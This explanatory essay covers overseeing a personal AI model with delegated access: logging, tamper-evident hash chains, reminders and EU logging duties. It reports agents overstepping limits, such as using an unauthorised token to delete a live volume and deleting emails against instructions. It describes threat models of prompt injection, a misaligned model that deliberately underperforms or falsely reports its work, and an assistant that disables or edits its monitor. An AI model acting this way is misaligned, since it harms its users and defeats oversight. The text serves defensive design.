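An unfamiliar login is urgent, but the assistant should first check whether it is a stranger's. Some assistants work through a browser on a remote server, so the unfamiliar location may be the assistant's own. Ruth may also be travelling or have given her accountant access. If the login is still unexplained, the assistant should warn her by phone or text message, because an intruder in the mailbox could read and delete an email. It should also stop sending mail and making transfers until she replies, and leave the login records untouched. Signing the stranger out is a modest step that Ruth could have approved in advance. Changing the password is riskier because it could lock her out while she is away and, with a Gmail account, would also cut off the assistant.

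### Too many questions or too little help

If the assistant asked Ruth about everything, she would soon approve its questions without reading them. Under the procedure, it therefore acts without asking when an instruction covers the action and she can easily reverse it, and it puts matters that can wait in a report. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

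Anthropic's figures show how much the design of the check affects the number of interruptions. Its reviewer begins with a quick filter, which wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by employees' Claude sessions. A slower second look at the flagged actions reduced that to 0.4%. An assistant that took 100 such actions a day would be wrongly blocked about 3,100 times a year with the filter alone and 146 times with the second look. But the second look also raised the share of dangerous actions missed in the set of 52 from 6.6% to 17%. Changing only how strict the reviewer is cannot reduce both kinds of error at once.

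Software can also block an action without asking the user about it. Anthropic's sends the refusal back to Claude with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops Claude and brings in the user. If no user can answer, it ends the session. That would suit the laptop, where nobody would see a question.

Consent to a type of action can further reduce the number of questions the assistant asks. Ruth could agree once to let it move exact duplicates to the trash, provided she understands what the rule covers. This rule would be much narrower than the blanket rules that many programmers save in Claude Code. Ruth can safely ignore a question about work she didn't request, because nothing changes if she doesn't answer. The assistant should still ask such questions only about decisions that matter.

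The opposite complaint is that a cautious assistant can do harm by leaving things alone. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and someone with power of attorney in Maine would not be diligent if they let the principal's property fall apart. Suppose Ruth's business website will lose its address in three days unless someone pays $15, and she is on a long flight with her phone off. If somebody else buys the address, she may never get it back. Waiting is the irreversible choice here, so the assistant has to apply step 2 to inaction as well.

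Ruth could prepare for this with a standing instruction to renew things she already owns, up to $50 each. Without one, the assistant should try every quick way of reaching her and may still have to let the address lapse. That would be a real loss, and most people would probably want the assistant to pay in this example. But false renewal notices are a common scam, and an assistant that can give itself extra authority in an emergency can be fooled by anyone who fakes an emergency. A standing instruction avoids this weakness and still lets the assistant act quickly, because Ruth sets the limits before any email arrives.

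### How conduct fails

In its account of the automated reviewer, Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What it might look like for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve | It deletes old videos so that the contracts will save |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what the action will affect | It empties a folder that it thinks is temporary |
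| Prompt injection | Text in a file, email or web page redirects the agent | It forwards her tax return to a stranger |
| A misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | It quietly does a job badly because it objects to it |

The procedure helps most with overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because in those cases the assistant is still trying to do what Ruth wants. Overeager behaviour is hard to spot, since the agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving. An attacker who has redirected the assistant will have it skip the questions, and a misaligned model may answer them falsely. Limits outside the model, such as mailbox access that does not allow sending, still work in both cases.

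An overeager agent and an overly powerful token led to a deletion at Railway, a software hosting company, in April 2026. According to Zitadel, a coding agent was working in a test environment when it found that its credentials did not match. It searched the computer's files and found a token that was meant for something else but gave access to all of Railway's controls for managing customers' systems. The agent used the token to delete a live service's data storage volume in nine seconds.

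Step 1 would have stopped the agent, because nobody had told it to use that token or touch the live service. Step 2 would also have stopped it, because nobody could have noticed and intervened within nine seconds. Railway reportedly concluded that the token should never have had so much power and that customers need a way to undo destructive commands, rather than blaming a rogue model. Zitadel sells software for controlling access, so it has an interest in that explanation, but both changes would have helped however the agent behaved. In Ruth's home, the equivalent of that token is the bank password saved in her laptop's browser.

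Instructions can also disappear during a task. In February 2026 a safety researcher asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, without doing either. According to Zitadel, the session grew so long that the software compressed its earlier part into a summary, which left out her restriction. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails. The deletion would have failed step 1 if the agent had still had her exact words, so the software should store such restrictions outside the conversation and show them to the agent before each action. Giving the agent read-only access would have been even safer.

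## Keeping records that can be checked later

When the assistant acts without asking, Ruth needs a way to find out afterwards what it did. An activity log lists, in time order, each thing the assistant did, to which resource and under which grant. It serves the same purpose as the accounts that agency law requires a human agent to keep. Ruth may not need the log for a year, and by then she can't rely on the assistant to remember why it did something.

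### What one entry should hold

Suppose that at 2:14 one morning the assistant finds two identical copies of a lease in Ruth's contracts folder and moves one to the trash. A useful entry for this deletion would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 02:14:07 | What else happened around then? |
| Resource | Cloud drive, file 20417, "Harlow lease (1).pdf" | Which file is gone? |
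| Operation | Move to trash; succeeded | What happened to it? |
| Grant | Drive grant of 3 January 2026: read, write, delete | Which access made this possible, and what should Ruth withdraw to prevent a repeat? |
| Instruction | Ruth, 3 January 2026: "Put my contracts in one tidy folder" | Did she ask for this? |
| State before | In contracts folder; hash 7c1e, same as "Harlow lease.pdf" | Was it really a duplicate? |
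| State after | In trash; "Harlow lease.pdf" unchanged | Is there still a good copy? |
| Undo | Restore from trash until 2 January 2027 | Can she get it back, and by when? |
| Agent | File-sorting subagent, started by the main assistant at 02:10 | Which agent did it, and who gave it the task? |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents (real ones are much longer than 7c1e). Identical files have the same hash, and in practice any change to a file changes its hash. Ruth can therefore check the claim that the lease was a duplicate even after the trash has emptied, if she trusts that the assistant recorded the correct hash.

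The instruction field should quote Ruth's exact words. An entry such as "user approved clean-up" would record only the assistant's interpretation, and Anthropic's automated reviewer has shown how easily software mistakes a vague remark for consent.

Surapani and colleagues also want a record of where the information behind an action came from. If the assistant forwards a tax return just after reading a stranger's email, the entry should identify that email. An investigator could then check the email for a hidden instruction.

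*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that logs commonly record inputs, outputs, timing and context. Fewer record the permissions that allowed an action or the agent's reasons for it. Software can copy inputs and outputs as they pass through, but a designer has to build in the link between each action and the permission that allowed it.

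Nobody can reliably fill these gaps later. Watson, one system in the survey, infers an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. If Ruth asks in March why a file disappeared in December, and the log doesn't include a reason, the assistant's answer will also be an inference.

### Reads and subagents

A log that covers only changes would miss many of the harms that worry Ruth most. Reading a file doesn't change it, so she can't discover a leak by inspecting the drive. Shane Mac's finance agent had read-only access when it posted his bank balance at work. After a break-in, a record of reads shows which passwords and keys the intruder may have seen. Ruth can also use it to check the assistant's reports. If the assistant says that all the contracts are in order, the log should show that it opened all of them.

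The drawback is volume. If the nightly job on Ruth's laptop reads all 38,000 files, it makes about 14 million reads a year. One entry per run, with an attached list of the files, would be enough for routine copying. Reads of a few sensitive folders, such as tax returns, could have their own entries.

When an assistant passes work to subagents, the log should record the handover as well as the subagents' actions. If the main assistant turns Ruth's request for a tidy folder into "remove superseded contracts", a subagent might delete a lease that is still in force. The subagent's entry would show that it followed its instructions, because the mistake happened in the handover. Wang and colleagues found that logs record such exchanges less consistently than individual actions. Every entry should therefore identify the task it belongs to, so that a reader can trace it back to Ruth's own words.

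Messages between agents can also expose data that never appears in the final result. Wang and colleagues describe AgentLeak, a tool that compares the messages with the result, and note that someone who inspects only the result may miss leaks inside the system.

### Comparing the assistant's log with the provider's

The assistant's software can record Ruth's instruction and which subagent carried it out. But a fault can leave entries out, and an attacker who controls the assistant may be able to make it write false ones. The drive company can keep its own log of every request that reaches it, whatever the assistant reports. That log won't show why the assistant made a request, or which subagent made it if all the subagents share a token.

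Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Logging inside an agent's software captures more context, while logging at its boundaries catches activity that the software does not report. Few of the designs they reviewed combine the two.

To compare the logs, a program outside the assistant's control needs a request number that appears in both, since their clocks may differ. Suppose that one night the drive company records 212 requests made with the assistant's token, and the assistant's log has 209 entries for the drive. The program matches 208 pairs and finds these differences:

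| Where the entry appears | Example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Drive company's log only (4 entries) | Someone created sharing links for four tax files | The assistant failed to log it, or someone else has the token |
| Assistant's log only (1 entry) | "Checked Morley contract" | The request never arrived, the assistant read a copy on the laptop, or it did not do the work |

Comparing only the totals would suggest that three entries are missing, but five have no match. The program should also compare the details of each matched pair, because the assistant may have recorded a move to the trash where the drive company recorded a permanent deletion.

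This comparison will miss some actions. The drive company will probably record anything the assistant does in Ruth's signed-in browser as her own activity, and it cannot see what happens to the copies on the laptop. A monitoring program that runs outside the agent's software, such as AgentSight in the survey, could record activity on the laptop. But the assistant has full control of the laptop and might be able to turn the monitor off or edit its records, so the monitor should send each entry to another machine immediately.

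Ruth can make the comparison only if the drive company gives her its log. Large organisations may get such information sooner than she does. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (May 2026) announced an "AI control center" for administrators. It combines security settings for generative AI and agents, and links to reports on how people use Gemini, Google's own AI. Google says it offers more detailed auditing of agents that access Workspace data. Some settings are still marked "Coming soon", and the tool is available only on the Enterprise Standard and Plus plans. The announcement does not specify what Google records about each action or for how long, so an administrator should check both before relying on the tool.

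### Detecting altered entries

Someone who wants to hide an action may edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by calculating a hash for each entry from its text and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash of entry i. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A much simpler function can show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of files in the entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 10.

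| Entry | Hash when written | Hash if someone changes 40 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moved 1 file to the trash | 71 | 71 |
| 2. Deleted 40 files | 37 | 01 |
| 3. Renamed 3 files | 62 | 10 |

The second hash was 37 because 7 × 71 + 40 is 537. After the edit, the sum is 7 × 71 + 4, or 501, so the hash should be 01. The third hash should also be different, even though nobody edited the third entry, because it depends on the second. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the stored values, 37 and 62, no longer match the text.

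However, a person who controls the whole log can replace those values with 01 and 10, which makes the chain consistent again. Only a copy of the original final hash, 62, kept somewhere else, would reveal the change. The logging software should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a place the assistant cannot alter. Ruth's mailbox is unsuitable because the assistant can delete her mail, but a text message to her phone would work. If the software sent a text every day, a forger could rewrite undetected only the entries made since the last one. The saved hash would also reveal the removal of the last few entries, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain.

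A hash chain cannot detect an action that the assistant never logged, or an entry that was false from the start. Finding those requires an independent record, such as one kept by the company that hosts the drive.

### How long to keep the log, and what it exposes

Ruth has 30 days to restore the lease, but she may still need to know what happened to it long after that. If the laptop's log kept entries for only six months, those from the first ten of its sixteen months would already be missing. It would be safer to keep records of changes for as long as the grant lasts and for some time afterwards.

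A log cannot restore a file by itself. The hash can confirm that a backup contains the right version of the lease, but nobody can rebuild the lease from the hash. If the owner rarely checks the drive, the designer could also keep old versions for a year instead of 30 days, so that changes can be undone for longer. This takes little storage. If the assistant changes 50 files a month and they average 2 megabytes, a year of old versions takes up about 1.2 gigabytes.

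Keeping a complete log would reduce Ruth's privacy, because it would describe her life in detail. The door lock's entries would show when she is usually out, and file names alone could reveal an illness or a divorce. The log would also contain information about her clients, who never agreed to this. If its entries quoted her emails, the log would be another copy that could remain after she disconnected the assistant, like the mail that Instinct kept after Claire Vo withdrew its access.

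A few measures would reduce the exposure:

- The log can hold file numbers and hashes instead of contents. For a short value such as a payment, someone could try every likely amount until the hash matched, so the software should add a secret random number before calculating it.
- Routine reads can expire sooner than changes, perhaps after 90 days.
- The chain can use a hash of each entry in place of its text. Ruth could then delete the text of an entry about a medical appointment without breaking the chain.

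Wang and colleagues propose finding the least a log can contain by removing one type of record at a time and testing whether the rest still support the analysis. They also suggest recording more detail when an agent's behaviour becomes suspicious. This would spare Ruth much of the exposure, but the more detailed records would start only after something looked wrong.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

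The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. It may also have a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring.

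Three articles contain the main logging duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the people or organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. Other laws, especially data protection laws, may change either period.

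None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. In general, a system on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly.

If Ruth lived in the EU, she would probably have no logging duties herself. The European Commission's *Recital 13* page explains that someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. This exemption would not cover her clients' contracts, which are professional, but tidying a folder is not a high-risk use. If she had the assistant rank applicants for a job in her business, Article 26 would probably apply to her.

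Her home hub is also unlikely to qualify. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used only for convenience or automation unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. That exception could matter if an assistant controlled a gas heater.

The assistant's maker might still have duties. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. This could cover many general assistants, but even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding. None of the three articles requires the maker to show Ruth the log, although data protection law may entitle her to a copy of her personal data.

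*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors would not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Such logs do not capture unclear delegation or problems in how people exercise oversight, which cause many serious failures in this work. Courts have not settled the legal point, but recording oversight would be useful in Ruth's log too, for example by noting who opened the log, when, and which entries they read.

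### A log that nobody opens

That record of oversight would be almost empty for most of Ruth's resources. If the assistant took 100 actions a day, she would have 36,500 entries to read in a year, which would take about 51 hours at five seconds each. Most app users in the survey by Balash and colleagues seldom reviewed even a short list of connected apps.

Software can search a long log for suspicious entries, and Wang and colleagues reviewed many studies that develop such tools. But they warn that shortening the log before analysis can remove important evidence, and Ruth would still have to respond to whatever the software found. The drive company has presumably recorded every nightly copy of her files since the copying began, but Ruth learned about it only when she went through the laptop for her inventory.

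## Reminding users of what they have handed over

Nothing prompted Ruth to look at the laptop until she made her inventory, and most people never make one. Surfacing means showing users a neglected resource or grant without waiting for them to look for it. Researchers have tried it with phone app permissions, and in 2026 several teams built tools that make an agent's work easier to check.

### Four ways to bring a grant back into view

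| Form | When Ruth would see it | What it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of all grants | When she opens it | A full review, such as her inventory | She has no reason to open it |
| Periodic digest | On a fixed date | Resources where nothing seems to happen | She skims a long one |
| Notice tied to an event | When something happens, such as the first use of a camera | Urgent or unusual activity | Slow damage triggers no notice |
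| Question about one grant | When a lease ends or a review is due | A decision she can make in seconds | Too many questions become another stream of prompts |

A dashboard is unlikely to help people who think they have granted little access, or that the access is harmless, because they have little reason to open it. *I'm not for sale* (2025) compared people's guesses of how many apps on their phones could access their location with the phones' actual settings. People tended to guess too low. On average, about 11 apps could access their location while in use, and about three could do so at any time. In the UK survey by Tahaei and colleagues, 31.4% of phone users saw no harm in permissions.

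An event notice could have alerted Ruth to the cameras on the day the assistant first used them. It would have been less useful for the laptop, where the same jobs run every night. A designer can partly solve this by also triggering a notice after 90 days without a visit from her. A digest covers all the quiet resources at once, and it is close to what people say they want. Nearly everyone in the Google study by Balash and colleagues wanted a yearly reminder.

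### What happened when phones sent reminders

The most useful field evidence is more than ten years old. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) followed 23 Android users for 22 days. For the first week they only recorded what the apps did. In the second week they gave participants AppOps, a tool for blocking individual app permissions, and announced it by email and text message. For the last eight days they also sent one reminder a day. Each reminder showed how many apps had used one kind of data, such as location or contacts, and how many times. It listed three of the apps and had a button that opened AppOps.

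The permission manager worked well without reminders at first. All but one of the participants opened it, and 15 of them blocked a total of 272 permissions. But the share of participants who opened it fell from 39% on its third day to 4% on its seventh. After the reminders began, participants blocked another 122 permissions, 95 of them in response to a reminder. Five of these participants had blocked nothing in the second week.

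Only 17 of the 125 reminders (13.6%) led participants to block an app's access to data within ten minutes. Participants opened AppOps after 53 reminders, chose to keep sharing after 31 and ignored 41. The 17 reminders that led to a block accounted for all 95 blocks, and about two-thirds of those blocks concerned a kind of data that the reminder had not mentioned. AppOps showed all of an app's permissions on one screen, which may be why people went on to block other kinds of data. A reminder about Ruth's cameras should therefore open a page that shows everything the assistant can do with the hub.

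The numbers in the reminders caught people's attention. All eight participants interviewed mentioned them, and one recalled thinking, "4182 [times] are you kidding me?" Ruth would probably react more strongly to "read 38,000 files last night" than to "has read access".

Repeating a reminder made it less effective. Participants opened AppOps after 23 of 41 first reminders about a kind of data, but after only 11 of 41 second reminders, sent four days later. Some reminders also failed because they came at a bad time. One participant kept getting them at work, and another dismissed one because it covered his running app during a run.

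The study had no control group, and everyone received the reminders after a week with AppOps, so some of the later blocks might have happened anyway. The steep fall in use of AppOps before the reminders suggests that few would have. The researchers also counted blocks without measuring whether they were good decisions, and three people later restored a permission because an app had stopped working properly. The participants were mostly young volunteers, and eight days of reminders can't show how people would respond to a monthly notice in its second year.

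Psychologists call a fading response to a repeated signal habituation. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) proposes to reduce it by not asking people about requests that they expect, can reverse or would not mind. Its researchers recorded how often apps used protected data on 36 people's phones for a week, then asked the owners which requests they would have refused. The results help designers choose what to ask about, but the study did not test repeated warnings. Anthropic's study offers more direct evidence of habituation, because its testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Nobody seems to have published a trial of monthly or quarterly permission reminders, so designers can only guess how soon people would tire of them.

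Almuhimedi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the related choice could cancel the notice's effect. A digest for Ruth should therefore put the button for removing the cameras right next to the information about them.

Other people can do some of the reminding. *Evaluating the Impact of Community Oversight for Managing Mobile Privacy and Security* (2023) reports a field study in which people managed phone privacy with others in their community. During the study, 61 participants (87%) changed at least one app permission. They changed 29 permissions on average, always to "deny". Only 11 people uninstalled an app. Taking part in a study about permissions draws attention to them, so community oversight can't explain all of the changes. Still, Ruth could ask her accountant or a sister to look through her list of grants once a year, if the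 list reveals nothing she wants to keep private.

### Making an agent's work quicker to check

Once a reminder has led Ruth to open the record, she has to make sense of it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 recorded runs of AI agents doing tasks on the web. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but a person checking the answer needed only about three of them. The HANSEL tool uses a language model to pick out the web pages an answer is based on. It then reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and searches, and highlights the relevant parts. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong town, the user can see the mistake and correct it on the same page.

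Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary chat page with source links for the other four. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. They corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without.

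Their confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. This is a concern because people who feel surer may check less next time. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the relevant pages in the 96 runs, and users can't easily tell from the pages it selects that others are missing.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a program of the same name that displays long agent runs as timelines and activity feeds. Eight participants answered questions about two recorded runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and their accuracy was 93% and 80% respectively. A score of 50% on the dashboard explains part of the accuracy gap. The quiz also included directions to the relevant information, and its questions were about facts, such as how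 the agent had spent its time. It did not test whether people would notice that something was wrong, which matters for Ruth because she would not know which questions to ask.

The participants in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) were closer to her position, because they reviewed long runs they had not watched. Atlas shows a run as a tree of the options the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. The ordinary log contained the same information, but the 14 participants, all researchers, often could not find it. They rated Atlas much higher than the log for understanding what the agent had decided. Suh and colleagues did not measure whether the participants understood those decisions correctly.

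Six of them then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. Most stayed in the chat window and did not discover the other views of the results on their own. All six had already used Atlas in the first study and had volunteered to use it again, so Ruth is even less likely to explore a special screen for reviewing her assistant's work.

In the controlled tests, participants checked the work because someone had asked them to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher was present throughout and had told participants to submit correct answers. Suppose instead that only one user in five looks. At the correction rates from the HANSEL test, the better display would raise the share of wrong answers that users correct from about 12% to about 14%. Getting two users in five to look at the ordinary display would raise it to 24%. Designers should therefore first work on getting people to look,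 and put the most important evidence in the reminder so that users don't have to find another screen.

### How often to remind

Each check takes some of Ruth's time, while a longer gap between checks lets an unseen fault do more damage. Suppose that a check costs c, that faults arise at a rate of λ per day, and that each fault loses ℓ per day until she sees it. If she checks every T days and always finds any fault, a fault lasts T/2 days on average. The total cost per day is

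c/T + λℓT/2

The first part is the cost of checking, which falls as T grows. The second is the expected damage, which rises. Their sum is lowest when the two parts are equal, so the best interval is

T = √(2c/(λℓ))

If a check costs $5 of Ruth's time, a fault arises once in 1,000 days and each fault costs $20 a day, the best interval between checks is about 22 days. Checks and damage together would then cost about $163 a year. Checking every 30 days would cost about $170, so a monthly notice is nearly as good. Checking once a year would cost over $1,300.

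Ruth will not find every fault, however. If each check catches a given fault with probability q, she needs 1/q checks on average to find it. The first comes after T/2 days on average and each further one adds T days, so the fault lasts T(1/q − 1/2) days. The best interval becomes

T = √(c/(λℓ(1/q − 1/2)))

If q is 0.136, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, the interval between checks is about 6 days. Ruth would make 60 checks a year, and the total cost would be about $600. A check that took twice as long but caught half of all faults would be better, because she would need it only every 18 days and the total cost would fall to about $400. This is a reason to send fewer, more informative notices.

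People may also get worse at checking when they do it often. If Ruth became so used to the notices that her catch rate fell to 5%, the formula would give a check every three or four days, which would probably tire her further. The formula also assumes that each check gives her an independent chance of noticing the fault, but someone who overlooks a subtle error in a contract once may well overlook it every time.

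All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured λ for an assistant like Ruth's, and the catch rate comes from programmers judging single commands. The square root reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If faults were four times as common, for example, the interval would only halve. Limiting losses in advance allows longer intervals between checks. If a fault in the savings grant could lose the full $500 a day, Ruth would need to check every four or five days even if she never missed anything. Lowering the limit to $20 a day would bring the interval back to 22 days.

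The formula fails when a loss is instant and irreversible. If the assistant sends Ruth's tax return to a stranger, the damage is done before any scheduled check. Only narrower access or approval in advance can help.

Deadlines cause a similar problem. A deleted file is easy to restore while it is in the trash but may be lost for good after 30 days. Five checks at six-day intervals, each with a 13.6% chance of finding the deletion, would have only a 52% chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.864^5).

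### Who should write the report

The assistant can write the reminder with little effort, and it may know the reasons for what it did. But it is then reporting on its own work. One participant in the *Atlas* trial understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, when the agent had failed to retrieve the right dataset. An attacker could also use a hidden instruction to make the assistant write something reassuring. Even an accurate reminder could omit something the user handed over, such as a laptop.

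American law has dealt with a similar problem in finance, where investment advisers may control the money of clients who seldom look at it. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's custody rule, someone other than the adviser keeps the record of the client's assets. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires an adviser with custody of clients' money to keep it with a "qualified custodian", usually a bank or broker. The custodian must hold it in a separate account for each client or in accounts that contain only clients' assets.

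The SEC's *Rule 206(4)-2 Supporting Statement* (2025) describes the other main safeguards:

- The adviser must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends statements directly to clients at least once a quarter. These list the client's holdings and every transaction.
- If the adviser sends statements too, they must urge clients to compare them with the custodian's.
- An independent accountant makes a surprise examination each year.

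Under an earlier version of the rule, advisers could send the quarterly statements themselves if an accountant did a surprise examination each year, according to the Federal Register's *Custody of Funds or Securities of Clients by Investment Advisers* (2009). In its guidance, the SEC (2010) told advisers who had been doing this that they now had to arrange for the custodian to send the statements.

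In Ruth's case, her bank and drive company correspond to the custodian, and her assistant to the adviser. The companies should supply the facts for the notice, such as the number of transfers or changed files. A program outside the assistant's control should sort them by a fixed rule, so that the assistant can't move its mistakes to the bottom. The assistant can add its reasons, as long as the notice labels them as the assistant's explanation. An independent program could conduct surprise examinations by comparing the assistant's log with the drive company's on days the assistant can't predict.

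A second AI model could help with this examination. AgentGUI includes a "manager" model that compares an agent's files with the task and sends the agent back if something is missing. In 50 runs with one small model, a single audit raised the share of completed tasks from 44% to 78%. A task counted as completed if the required files existed, so the experiment does not show that the manager can find subtle errors.

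The custody rule has limits as a model. It covers advisers who hold clients' assets, not AI assistants. An accountant can ask a custodian how much cash a client has, but it is harder to confirm that 38,000 files still contain what they should. A bank's records show that a transfer happened, but not whether Ruth wanted it. Quarterly statements don't help clients who never open them, and a fault can go undiscovered for months between yearly examinations.

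The custodian may not be independent either. When the SEC tightened the rule, it added requirements for cases in which the adviser and the custodian are connected. Google is in a comparable position when its assistant, Gemini, works in a Gmail account, because it both runs the assistant and keeps the record.

The rule may also change. According to Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back*, a law firm's commentary, the SEC withdrew a proposed "Safeguarding Rule" in June 2025, after most of the industry had called it too broad, and later put custody back on its agenda. The SEC's latest plans would loosen the separation in places. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports that a proposal of 1 October would let advisers hold clients' crypto assets themselves in limited circumstances. Shaw's *SEC seeks to ease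 advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (2026) adds that advisers could trade for clients at their own discretion without triggering the custody requirements. The proposal is not final, and the case for an independent record of an assistant's work does not depend on it.

### Ruth's monthly notice

A notice with five questions would be long enough for Ruth to skim, so the program needs a way to choose. It can give each grant one to three points for its power, for how little of its activity Ruth sees, and for how hard the damage would be to undo. Multiplying the points gives this ranking:

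| Grant | Power | Time unseen | Hard to undo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old laptop | 3: full control, plus a saved bank password | 3: never opened in 16 months | 3: no backup known to be good | 27 |
| Second savings account | 2: up to $500 a day | 3: never opened in 9 months | 2: possible until the bank's deadline | 12 |
| Home hub | 2: cameras and door lock | 2: uses the lock, has never checked the cameras in 6 months | 3: nobody can take back leaked footage | 12 |
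| Main mailbox | 3: could receive login codes for other accounts | 1: reads the inbox daily | 3: nobody can take back a sent email | 9 |
| Cloud drive | 2: any file | 2: opens about 200 files a year | 2: possible for 30 days after a deletion | 8 |

The savings account comes before the hub because it has gone unseen for longer. The points are rough judgements, and adding them instead of multiplying would put the savings account, the hub and the mailbox level at seven. The laptop would still be first and the drive last. The December notice asks about the top three:

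> **Your assistant's access: December 2026**
>
> 1. **Old laptop.** It has 40 scheduled jobs, and you have not opened it in 16 months. Should the assistant keep its access? *If you don't answer by 20 December, we will pause its access and the jobs. All files will stay.*
> 2. **Second savings account.** Your bank reports one transfer last month, of $60. The assistant can move up to $500 a day. Should we keep that limit? *If you don't answer by 20 December, we will lower the limit to one $60 transfer a month.*
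> 3. **Home hub.** You use the door lock. The assistant can also use the cameras. Should it keep camera access? *If you don't answer by 20 December, we will end camera access. The lock will still work.*
>
> We have no questions about your mailbox or cloud drive this month.

The user makes one yes-or-no decision for each item. The phone reminders in the study by Almuhimedi and colleagues offered three options, and nine of the 23 participants did not understand the one labelled "Show me more before I make changes".

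If Ruth ignores the notice, the assistant loses some of its access, whereas ignoring a phone reminder left every permission in place. The notice is therefore still useful if she never reads it. This doesn't treat her silence as consent, because silence can only remove permissions. She should be able to restore any permission in one step if the change causes trouble.

The laptop was the hardest item to make safe because its nightly copy of the drive might be Ruth's only backup. Pausing the job would leave the originals and the existing copy in place, so she would lose protection only for later changes. The January notice should mention this. January would also be the time to ask whether the assistant still needs to send and delete mail, and whether it needs any folder on the drive apart from the contracts.

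In a month with no questions, the program should still send one line to confirm that it is working. Otherwise Ruth would not be able to tell a quiet month from a broken reminder. Like the daily hash from the log, the notice should go to her phone as a text message, where the assistant cannot delete it.

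## Testing whether problems would be noticed

The monthly notice gives Ruth a reason to look, but neither she nor the designer knows whether she would find a problem if there were one. A month without complaints doesn't show that she would, because people complain only about faults they have noticed. An outsider judging the arrangement needs measures that would show poor results if it were failing.

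### Five measures

One of these measures relies on planted checks, which are harmless, known problems that someone inserts to see whether a reviewer notices them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grants not inspected for 90 days | Grants the user has not checked in that time, divided by all grants | Opening a page counts even if the user reads nothing |
| Access unused | Permissions the assistant has not used in 90 days, divided by all its permissions | The assistant may use a permission that its task did not need |
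| Time from fault to notice | Date someone noticed, minus date the fault began | It leaves out faults that nobody has found |
| Catch rate on planted checks | Plants noticed, divided by plants inserted | Plants may be easier to spot than real faults |
| Harmful actions still reversible when noticed | Harmful actions someone could still undo, divided by all those found | A trivial action counts as much as a disaster |

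Before Ruth made her inventory, the first measure was 100% for access settings, because she had never checked them for any of her five grants. It was 40% for contents, because she had never opened the savings account or the laptop. The second measure can make a grant look better than it is. For example, the assistant uses its permission to make transfers every month, but it moves only $60 of the roughly $15,000 that a limit of $500 a day allows in 30 days.

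*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives figures for the third measure from an AI agent system that Wu runs. Some failures turned an internal error into believable but false output, and people took between 13 hours and 60 days to notice them. While thousands of automated tests passed, a person eventually found about 70% of all the silent failures by reading the product as an ordinary user would, which nobody does with Ruth's savings account.

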